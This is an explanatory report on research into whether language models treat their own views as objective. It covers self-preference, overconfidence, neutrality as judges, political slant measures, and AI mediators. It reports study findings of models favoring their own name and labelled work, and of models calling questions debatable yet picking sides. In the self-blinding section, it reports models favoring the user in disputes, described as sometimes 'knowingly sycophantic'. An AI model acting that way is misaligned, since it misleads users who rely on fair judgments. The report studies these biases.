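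The models' explanations suggest that they were answering a different question. Germani and Spitale think the models judge a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to have, whereas a naive realist would judge everyone's statements from their own viewpoint. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwanese independence was 85 percent when it came from "a person" and 0 percent when it came from "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95 percent to 0 when the author became "a person from the USA".

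Telling a model that it had written a statement lowered average agreement for three of the four models and raised it slightly for o3-mini. If the models treated their own views as the standard, agreement should have risen. There were exceptions on particular topics, such as the origin of COVID-19, where Mistral agreed 98.3 percent with statements it had supposedly written and about 95 percent with those attributed to the other models. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement by Grok in favor of Taiwanese independence fell from 50 percent without a source to 0 percent when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author. DeepSeek seems to have applied the same national stereotype to itself.

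The study shows that source labels bias these models, which are now old, but not whether the models would admit it.

### Preferring one's own name

Models can strongly favor their own names over those of other models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "peace" and "hate", and asked them to write one of two model names after each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, tested on their companies' public websites, made between 87 and 98 percent of these choices in their own favor, compared with the 50 percent expected from a model with no preference.

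GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, which lets other software use a model. It scored 51 percent against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini. This is probably because the website adds a hidden instruction that identifies the model as ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

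Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT brought its scores back above 90 percent. When the line said it was Gemini, the model favored GPT over Gemini in only 0.2 percent of its choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, but its preference for Gemini fell only to near neutral when the line identified it as ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo.

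The preference extended to the models' makers and chief executives, and affected how the models evaluated job candidates and AI products. Telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make it favor ChatGPT, so the mention of a name alone didn't explain the preference. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased had little effect on the models' preferences, and none on Gemini's.

Lehr and colleagues argue that a model that was only playing a part would have become neutral when told to. That isn't conclusive, since a model could follow the line about its identity but not the one about neutrality. Either way, a preference that moves to a rival when one line of the prompt changes is weak evidence that the model is attached to a particular set of views.

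### Preferring one's own work

Self-preference among LLM judges matters more in practice but is harder to measure, because a judge that gives its own text the highest score may be biased, or the text may be the best. *Play Favorites* (2025) found little or no self-preference in GPT, Claude and Mistral models on most criteria, though most models showed more of it on open-ended questions than on summaries.

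A judge may also favor a text simply because its style is familiar. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that models were more likely than people to choose items with sales pitches written by a language model.

Labeling text with a model's name also brings in that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each chose their own text 45 to 50 percent of the time when it had no label. With the true names attached, Claude's rate rose to 60 percent, while Gemini's fell to 11 percent.

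Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided these problems by giving the judges no model-written text at all. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, and did so 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. In simplified form, the researchers' statistical model was

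score = baseline + judge's leniency + quality of the selecting model's choices + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0)

so that β is what remains of self-preference once harsh judges and good selectors have been taken into account. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than others, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. After it, β was 0.18 with all ten judges and 0.003 without two that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The judges had no measurable preference for their own work when they didn't know whose it was.

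In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Because the labels didn't include model names, reputation can't explain the difference.

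Preferring your own work is different from thinking your view is objective. A novelist who likes her own books best isn't a naive realist if she readily admits that she is biased. Another novelist may think little of her own prose and still be a naive realist, because she believes that anyone who disagrees with her about a rival's book must be jealous.

Chae and colleagues' labels would make a good test of the blind spot, because the researchers know how much the labels change each judge's scores. An experimenter could ask every judge how much the label affected its own score and how much it would affect another model's. The judges would have a blind spot if, for example, they estimated 0.1 points for themselves and 0.4 for the others when the real effect was 0.4 for everyone.

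### Debaters who both expect to win

A model might also judge itself too favorably by being overconfident. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each speech, the debater privately estimated its chance of winning. The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves.

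| Average estimate, in percent | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies that could see each other's estimates | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50 percent | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Only one side can win, so the debaters' true chances of winning must add up to 100 percent. If both say 72.9 percent, their estimates add up to 145.8 percent, an average excess of 22.9 points each. By the final speech, the excess had grown to 33.3 points each. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

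The 60 debates had 120 debaters and 60 winners, so well-calibrated estimates of the chance of winning would average 50 percent, even though both sides of a single debate could have good reasons for optimism before seeing the other's speech. The average should also stay at 50 percent throughout the debates, because hearing the other side's arguments should lower some debaters' confidence about as much as it raises others'. Instead, the average rose in every round.

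The researchers asked for the estimates as bets and told the models to think of them as dollar amounts. That could have inflated the estimates, since someone who is only 60 percent sure of winning might still bet everything. But the copies that were told their chance was 50 percent started at 50 on average, so the models seem to have understood the bets as probabilities. College debaters are overconfident too, and put their chances of winning at 65 percent in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

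Expecting a judge to agree with you resembles the naive realist's expectation that reasonable people will. But the researchers assigned the sides, so the models were confident in positions they hadn't chosen and may not have favored by default. The estimates also concern who would win, not which side was right or whether the opponent was biased. (Whether debates lead judges to the truth is a separate question.)

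### Self-blinding

Someone who suspects that an applicant's gender influenced their hiring decision can't decide again without knowing the applicant's gender. They can only imagine what they would have decided, and people do this badly. In research on hindsight bias, for example, people who know how something turned out misjudge what they would have predicted beforehand.

A language model can set aside biasing information better than a person can, because a fresh copy of it has only the information in its prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) describe self-blinding, in which the model removes the biasing details and sends the rest to a new copy of itself for a decision. The difference between that decision and the one the model makes with the details included measures the bias in that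 case, which is impossible with a person.

They tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, varying the person's race and gender. They measured each answer in log-odds,

log-odds = ln(probability of yes / probability of no)

On this scale, a shift of 1.34 raises a 50 percent chance of yes to 79 percent or lowers it to 21 percent. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those of a copy that wasn't shown the person's race or gender.

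| | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Given a version without them in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Most reduced the models' average favoritism toward particular groups but changed individual decisions in other ways. The fourth row is the most relevant to the blind spot because it requires a model to work out how the information has affected it. Both models did this very badly, which shows poor self-knowledge but not that either model treats others as more biased.

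Christian and Mazor removed the identifying details themselves and gave the models the blinded copy's answer, which both models usually adopted. Their answers were then closer to the blinded ones than with no special instruction, and no longer significantly favored any group. When the models had to call the copy themselves, they did so in at most 35 percent of cases, and their messages to it sometimes included pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

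Self-blinding worked less completely on 60 personal disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dirty dishes. Each prompt gave both people's accounts and said which person was the user. Both models strongly favored the user, and telling GPT-4.1 not to made it favor the other person. The blinded copy saw the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Its answer greatly reduced the bias but didn't remove it, partly because the models followed that answer more often when it favored the user. Qwen followed it 94 percent of the time when it favored the user and 89 percent when it didn't, and GPT-4.1 83 and 76 percent. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The models had seen the blinded answer, but differences of five and seven points are weak evidence of intent.

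Self-blinding can only remove information in the prompt. A model's stance on abortion comes from its training, so a fresh copy will have the same stance. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that either is impartial.

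## Do models stay neutral when they judge questions without an agreed answer?

A model with a stance on abortion may still judge an argument about it fairly, just as a referee with a favorite team can call fouls correctly. A judge can also prefer one case and still think the people behind the other are informed and honest, so taking a side isn't necessarily naive realism. But if a model described a question as open when asked, yet favored the same side whenever it had to judge, it would be using its own answer as an undisclosed standard, which is at least close to naive realism.

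### Four ways to count neutrality

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this with about 900 questions from ten datasets, each question having two defensible answers. The datasets cover:

- public controversies, such as whether the DREAM Act is good for America
- unsolved scientific questions, such as whether there are parallel universes
- questions on which websites contradict one another
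- moral dilemmas
- everyday quarrels from Reddit
- who or what caused an accident
- etiquette (two datasets)
- matters of taste, such as live or recorded music
- short stories with a missing middle that the reader has to guess

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which are now old. Each worked in three roles, as an answerer, a judge and a debater, and the judge worked in two ways. That makes four measures of neutrality:

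- **Answering.** The model reasoned in writing and then chose yes, no or a neutral option such as "debatable". Choosing the neutral option counted as neutral.
- **Comparing.** One copy of the model wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side. Another copy picked the better case or declared a tie, which counted as neutral.
- **Scoring.** The judge scored each case separately out of ten. Equal scores counted as neutral.
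- **Debate.** Two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. Again, a tie counted as neutral.

The table shows the percentage of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets.

| | Answering | Comparing | Scoring | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0 | 38 | 23 |
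| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |

All five models took sides far more often when they compared two cases than when they answered questions. On the public controversies, they gave neutral answers 90 to 99 percent of the time but declared ties in only 0.3 to 18 percent of comparisons. The scoring and debate columns vary more by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was as neutral when scoring as when answering, and the smaller Llama was only 7 points less neutral in debates than when answering.

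The models weren't neutral on every topic when answering, either. GPT-4o chose the neutral option only 22 percent of the time on the questions about causes.

Some of the neutrality in the first column also came from offering a neutral option. When Radharapu and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4o without one, its share of neutral answers fell from 71 to 38 percent, averaged over nine of the datasets. On questions where websites disagree, it fell from 85 to 31 percent. It fell less on the public controversies, from 94 to 78 percent, perhaps because post-training had targeted such subjects.

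### Should people become vegetarian?

An appendix to the paper shows how GPT-4o handled one question, whether to become vegetarian, in every role. When it answered the question, it listed three arguments for and three against, and concluded that the decision was personal. When it compared two written cases, it chose the vegetarian one all three times. When it scored the cases, it gave the vegetarian one 8 in all three rounds and the other one 7, 7 and 8, so it counted as neutral in only one round. After the debate, it again decided in favor of vegetarianism.

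The vegetarian case was better argued, and a judge who eats meat might also have chosen it, so GPT-4o's choice doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden opinion, though it looks like one. The vegetarian case cited the American Dietetic Association and a United Nations figure for livestock emissions, while the other cited no sources and gave no figures. GPT-4o mentioned the sources in all three explanations of its choice, and in one it also criticized the other side for praising balanced diets instead of answering the question.

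GPT-4o also wrote both cases, so its stance could have led it to write a better case for the side it preferred. Radharapu and colleagues argue that models can make about equally good cases for either side, because judges' scores for the two sides differed by only 1.13 points on average. But in a head-to-head comparison, a small difference is enough to decide the winner.

(When it scored the vegetarian case, GPT-4o said each time that a more balanced answer would have been better. The copy that wrote the case had been following an instruction to argue one side.)

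### Does picking a winner mean taking a side?

Calling a question debatable is different from declaring a tie. Someone who thinks reasonable people can disagree about vegetarianism may still find one essay about it better than another. The prompt for comparing cases listed qualities for the judge to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and detail, but didn't include a question about which side was right. Much of the fall in GPT-4o's neutrality on public controversies, from 94 percent to 18, may therefore come from the change of task.

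The debates make a fairer comparison because the judge was asked which answer was more likely to be correct. As the judge, GPT-4o was neutral on 28 percent of the public controversies. This is better evidence that it took sides on questions it had called debatable, although it still had to base its decision on the arguments made in the debate.

Equal scores are an even stranger measure of neutrality. Judges gave most cases high scores. If a judge gave each case a 7, 8 or 9 at random, the two scores would match a third of the time, and four of the five models gave matching scores 29 to 38 percent of the time. A scale with half points would probably have made the same judges look less neutral.

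The researchers also replaced each written case with a single word, such as "yes" or "no". GPT-4o then declared a tie on 98 percent of the public controversies. It may have had no preference without the arguments, or it may have disliked both answers for being short, since it gave nearly all the one-word answers on public controversies the lowest mark when it scored them separately. It declared ties only 32 percent of the time on the questions about causes, which suggests that it had views on those.

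These percentages don't show which side a judge favored. A judge would score zero for neutrality if it picked a side at random, always agreed with the political left, or always chose whichever case came first. A judge's rate of ties hardly changed when other models did the debating, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that the judge kept choosing the same side.

Radharapu and colleagues noticed some leanings in the judges' explanations. In moral dilemmas, the judges often preferred to save more lives. On scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, they tended to say no. These may be real stances, but the researchers didn't count how often each leaning appeared.

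An experimenter could separate a judge's stance from the quality of the writing by again comparing models whose default answers differ, and by giving the citations to the case for eating meat in half of the runs. If GPT-4o still chose vegetarianism when the other side had the better sources, the debate coach would no longer be a good comparison.

### Where is the center?

Model judges also rate how politically slanted a text is, which is closer to what the students who watched the news from Beirut did. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), models play through political scenarios, such as a dispute over police cameras, and other models score what they write. The researchers first checked their three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three texts whose politics the researchers already knew. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the left-leaning text averaged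 50.1, the balanced one 15.5 and the right-leaning one −62.3.

It would be natural to conclude that the judges see the world from somewhere left of center, but the scale could produce this result without their help. The judges never placed a text between left and right directly. They rated it from 0 to 20 on ten traits, and the researchers combined the ratings:

score = Σ weight × (rating − 10)

Traits that the researchers associate with the left have positive weights, and traits they associate with the right have negative ones. "Nuanced pragmatism", which means balancing competing values, counts as left with a weight of 0.875, while "moral certainty" counts as right with a weight of −1.

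A balanced text should do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose the judges rate it 18 for nuance, 4 for moral certainty and exactly 10 for everything else:

0.875 × (18 − 10) + (−1) × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = 13

That is most of the 15.5 points, and the text has no political content. Khetan and Khetan conclude that judges don't treat neutrality as perfectly centered, but it is equally reasonable to conclude that neutrality doesn't fall exactly at the center of this scale.

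The result resembles the hostile media effect mainly in that the judges rated a text meant to be balanced as slanted. Partisans see a slant *against* their own side, so a left-leaning judge showing the effect would place a balanced text on the right. Here the average score was on the left, and the scores varied little (a standard deviation of 1.6), although the researchers had chosen the judges for their different politics. The researchers also didn't ask the judges whether the text was unfair.

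With news articles, models seem to make nearly the opposite mistake to partisans. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models sort 12,000 articles into left, center and right. AllSides, a service that rates media bias, had labeled equal numbers of the articles as each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the label 48 percent of the time, when guessing would match 33 percent. The models chose "center" too often, including for many articles that AllSides had labeled left or right, whereas the students were quick to see a slant.

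Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about calling anything partisan. However, the labels are only a rough guide, and an article labeled "left" may contain little that a careful reader would call slanted. The models could be right to classify such an article as center.

In the same study, models also wrote deliberately slanted summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro labeled the slant. It recognized 89 percent of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries as left, but only 61 percent of its right-leaning ones as right. Gemini may be worse at noticing a slant to the right, or GPT-5 may write a milder one. These explanations are hard to separate when one model writes the summaries and another judges them.

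To test for the hostile media effect itself, researchers would give the same balanced article to models with opposite stances on its subject and have each model rate which way the article leaned, and how far. If each model rated the article as favoring the other side, the models would be showing the same effect as the students.

### Why judges disagree with one another

To a naive realist, disagreement suggests that somebody has failed to see something. For LLM judges, researchers can check whether this is so.

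Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 models which of two responses was better, for 50,013 pairs of responses. They also asked the judges to compare the responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the separate comparisons, against 91.9 percent when they chose the same winner. (Those figures leave out two judges that depended heavily on the order of the responses. With them, the first figure is 83.6 percent.)

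In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two responses about working out at home. All 19 rated response B as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated response A as more insightful. The judges largely agreed on the qualities of each response but disagreed about which qualities mattered more.

Cao and colleagues describe each judge's priorities with a set of weights:

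probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here each d is 1 if response A has more of a quality and −1 if B does, each w is the weight the judge gives that quality, b is a general tendency to choose A, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose A is more insightful, B is more specific, and b is 0. If a judge gives insight a weight of 2 and specificity a weight of 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability of choosing A is 73 percent. If the weights are swapped, the total is −1 and the probability is 27 percent.

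Each judge's fitted weights were very stable, but the weights differed a good deal between judges (average correlation of 0.61). One version of Google's Gemma gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. This is a preference about chatbots rather than politics, but it could easily decide a close contest between two political arguments.

This supports the more mundane explanation of GPT-4o's vegetarian verdicts, since a judge that gives citations a lot of weight would choose the side that had them. The evidence is indirect, though, because these were general collections of responses, not arguments for opposite sides of a dispute. The judges' perceptions also didn't always match. When they chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5 percent of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time. If two judges disagree about which case has its facts right, one of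 them may well have missed something.

Seven people who judged 21 of the disputed pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 57.6 percent of the winners and 92.8 percent of the separate qualities. So a person who assumes an opponent must have overlooked something may often be wrong about why they disagree. These results don't show what an LLM judge assumes about other judges, which a test of naive realism would have to measure.

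### Neutrality and accuracy

A judge should sometimes take a side, although this report has so far treated doing so as something to explain. Accuracy means giving the right answer where there is one, so a judge that stays neutral, favoring neither answer, is wrong when one answer is clearly better.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* includes "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" in its collection of questions because websites contradict one another about it. Websites also disagree about many other things, and a model that answered "debatable" to all of them would score perfectly for neutrality. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether the Adam and Eve question belongs in the collection.

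Where they had people's answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70 percent gave the same answer. For the moral dilemmas and the questions about causes, that means at most 17 of 25 people agreed. People can split this way because they hold different values, or because some of them misread a complicated story.

A judge may also reject a case because it contains a mistake. In one of the stories about causes, Jim turns on his lamp, then Carol and Bob turn on theirs, and the circuit breaker fails because three lamps are on. The question is whether Jim caused the failure. In its case for yes, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that Jim was the third person to turn on a lamp, but he was the first. A judge that preferred the case for no would count as having taken a side, even if it was only checking the facts.

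Nobody knows what the ideal score on such a test would be. Suppose that 20 of 100 disputed questions have a good answer. An ideal model would take sides on those 20 and stay neutral on the other 80, so it would be neutral 80 percent of the time. A model that was always neutral would get 20 questions wrong. But a model could also match the ideal score of 80 percent and still have taken sides on the wrong 20 questions.

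Choosing the 20 is itself contested, and naive realism can affect that choice too. People will see cowardice or bias in the answer "debatable" if they are certain about Adam and Eve, or in a firm answer if they think the question is open.

Before a model can be neutral about open questions, it has to decide which questions are open. At that stage, it could treat its own answer as objective without appearing to take a side in an open dispute. An experimenter could test for this by asking models with different stances which questions reasonable people can disagree about. Suppose one model tended to call questions settled when it had a firm stance and open when it didn't, and another model with opposite stances called the same questions settled. At least one of them would be mistaking its own confidence for agreement among informed people.

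### What developers ask for

Developers have to decide partly in advance how neutral a model should be, because they train it on rules about contested topics. OpenAI said an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

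Two of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec bear on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, though that judgment is about the whole document.

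Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It attributes this principle to Claude's constitution, the document with final authority over how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic also wants responses to help people reach their own conclusions instead of steering them toward a viewpoint.

The two companies want much the same thing for the person asking, but their wording suggests different tests. One could check whether a model promotes an agenda by reading a single answer, but checking for equal rigor requires comparing how the model handles requests from both sides. Neither phrase requires the model to rate both sides equally. A judge could examine two cases with equal rigor and find one better, and GPT-4o's vegetarian verdict would pass if the model would have given as much weight to citations on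 the other side.

Equal rigor is also hard for models to grade. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders of even-handedness on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't engaged with the request. An evasive response like this would look neutral in a count of how often a model takes a side, even if the model treated the two sides unequally by giving the other a full answer.

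The choice of scale affects the result here too. A model that closely followed either company's wording would probably weigh competing values and avoid sounding morally certain. *PoliticsBench* would score both habits as left-leaning.

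## What does this mean for AI mediators?

A mediator helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement but can't impose one, while an arbitrator hears both sides and decides for them. A biased arbitrator can rule for the side it prefers, but a biased mediator can only influence what the parties hear from each other and which settlements they consider. Language models now do some of both, mediating in experiments and drafting real arbitration decisions.

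A naive realist mediator would treat its own answer as the reasonable one and anyone who rejected it as the obstacle to a deal. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI mediator for this. Researchers have instead tested whether AI mediators help people settle disputes, and whether models alter the opinions in people's writing when they summarize or reword it.

### Where a stance could enter

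Suppose the parents at a school are divided over banning phones, and the model mediating between them favors a ban. When it summarizes the two sides, it might give the supporters' reasons in full but describe the opponents as merely anxious. When it rewords an opponent's angry message, it might remove an argument along with the insults. It might then propose three options, all of them bans. If the opponents rejected all three, the model would have to judge whether they were being unreasonable.

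Naive realism would matter most in the model's final judgment, because a slanted summary or a narrow set of options could come from skewed training text, without the model drawing any conclusion about the people who disagree with it.

Evidence from other tasks points in both directions. Models that called a question debatable often still picked a winner when they compared arguments about it. But models also tend to explain people's behavior charitably, which might make them slow to accuse a party of bad faith. (A mediator that hears each party in private also has to avoid siding with whoever is telling the story.)

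### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller believed the customer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They could make a deal over the refund, the reviews and any apologies, or walk away.

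GPT-4o always played the customer. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had another paid participant as mediator, and 59 had none. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated from 1 to 10 whether the mediator should intervene. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote the intervention.

The AI mediator didn't reliably produce more settlements. Someone walked away in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58 percent with a human mediator, and 54 percent with no mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

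The AI mediator seemed to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI's interventions to 0.18 just after, while human mediators had no reliable effect. But the emotion ratings came from another model, GPT-4.1, and they agreed only moderately with people's ratings for anger (a correlation of .58) and hardly at all for fear (.03).

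The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, while human mediators did so at 7 percent of theirs. It might propose that the customer return the jersey for a full refund but pay the postage. The human mediators more often told both sides that they would have to compromise somehow.

Trade-offs work best when the parties care about different things. Each seller divided 100 points among the four issues, and Hale and Gratch measured the room for trades as

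integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two parties' points

The score for how much the parties' priorities differ is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. The customer always put 57 points on the refund and between 13 and 16 on each other issue. A seller with the average seller's priorities would score 0.08 with this customer, and a seller who cared only about removing the customer's bad review would score 0.77. The parties' combined gains rose more steeply with this score under the AI mediator than under human ones, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056).

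A mediator that proposes solutions has more opportunities to favor one than a mediator that only helps people talk. The instructions also said mediators could step in when a party made unreasonable demands that the other couldn't possibly meet, so mediators had to judge what the other party could accept. We can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-5 used its own view of the quarrel as the standard, because nobody established beforehand which party it thought was right. The human mediators were also novices, and a dispute with a machine over a jersey may be a poor guide to a political dispute between people.

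### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine mediates by drafting statements that a divided group might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five UK residents, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank the drafts.

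According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the software held a simulated election among 16 drafts and kept the winner, repeating this until it had four winners. The real members ranked these four and criticized the top one. The software then wrote revised versions, which the members also ranked.

In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. These mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and were promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside raters also thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion, which is the study's closest measure of whether a mediator imposes its view.

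The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after mediation. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. But it also rose in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

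An AI mediator's own leanings might sway participants. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57 percent, which a left-leaning model would not easily explain.

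Tessler and colleagues tested this suspicion by checking whether groups moved further toward a position when more of the machine's statements fell on that side of the group's median opinion. They found no reliable relationship (p = 0.15) and concluded that bias in the model didn't cause the shifts. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the estimated relationship was positive, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A comparison between groups would also have trouble detecting a slant that was equally strong in all of them.

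The machine's treatment of dissent is more reassuring. Its first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. After members wrote their criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. It would presumably have fallen if the machine had dismissed people who objected.

Letting the members vote limits what a slanted mediator can do, but they can vote only on the drafts it gives them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the original system had no special mechanism to make its drafts represent the range of opinion. They add that the model predicting the votes may misread some people, such as those who write in nonstandard English, more than others. The rule for counting the votes also affects how much influence a minority has.

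### Agreement without understanding

Critics object to the goal of consensus as well as the mechanism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimizes for it may work against his idea of free discussion.

Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the 2024 result is "underdetermined". The participants may have thought through one another's views and found common ground, or the machine may have found wording that nobody minded. Participants would rate the statement highly in either case.

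Flechtner suggests telling these apart with the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as cost or fairness, and rank some policies. For each pair of people, ρ_C is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and ρ_P is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Then

index = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ_C − ρ_P|

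If two people's ratings of the considerations and rankings of the policies both correlate at −0.3, they score a perfect 1, because they disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about what matters. If their policy rankings correlate at 0.9 but their ratings at only 0.2, they want the same policy without sharing the reasons for it, and they score 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4.

This is a better measure than agreement if the aim is to reduce the parties' own naive realism. People who can trace a dispute to different priorities have less reason to blame it on bias. A bland statement that everyone signs could leave each side believing that the other has finally become reasonable.

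Flechtner also reports that groups of five AI agents began their discussions with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. If a single model's drafts also vary this little, members may be choosing among versions of the same compromise.

### Influence without a stance

A mediator can affect which outcome a group reaches without favoring that outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people held five-minute discussions in groups of three about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In the larger of two experiments, the groups had no facilitator, an LLM that summarized the discussion, or an LLM that looked for problems such as premature agreement and asked questions.

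The facilitators, both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But compared with having no facilitator, the summarizer lowered the average share that participants gave to the Global Fund for Women by 3.8 percentage points, and the questioner lowered it by 5.5 points.

If Gemini leaned left, as many models do on questionnaires, we might have expected it to favor a women's rights charity. Parisi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation from the transcripts. The facilitators often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made an outlier look like a serious option. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation still needs to be tested. If it is right, even a mediator with no stance could influence a settlement through which proposals it repeats.

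### What happens to a reworded message

Rewording can make people more willing to listen. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), people rated reworded opinion headlines from the American channel MSNBC as less biased than the originals, and the effect was larger among conservatives. This result supports using a model to tone down partisan language, but a message can also seem less biased because its meaning has changed.

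Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured such changes. They had nine models improve social media posts on subjects including abortion, feminism and atheism, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the slant of an edit was

slant = score of the edited post − score of the original

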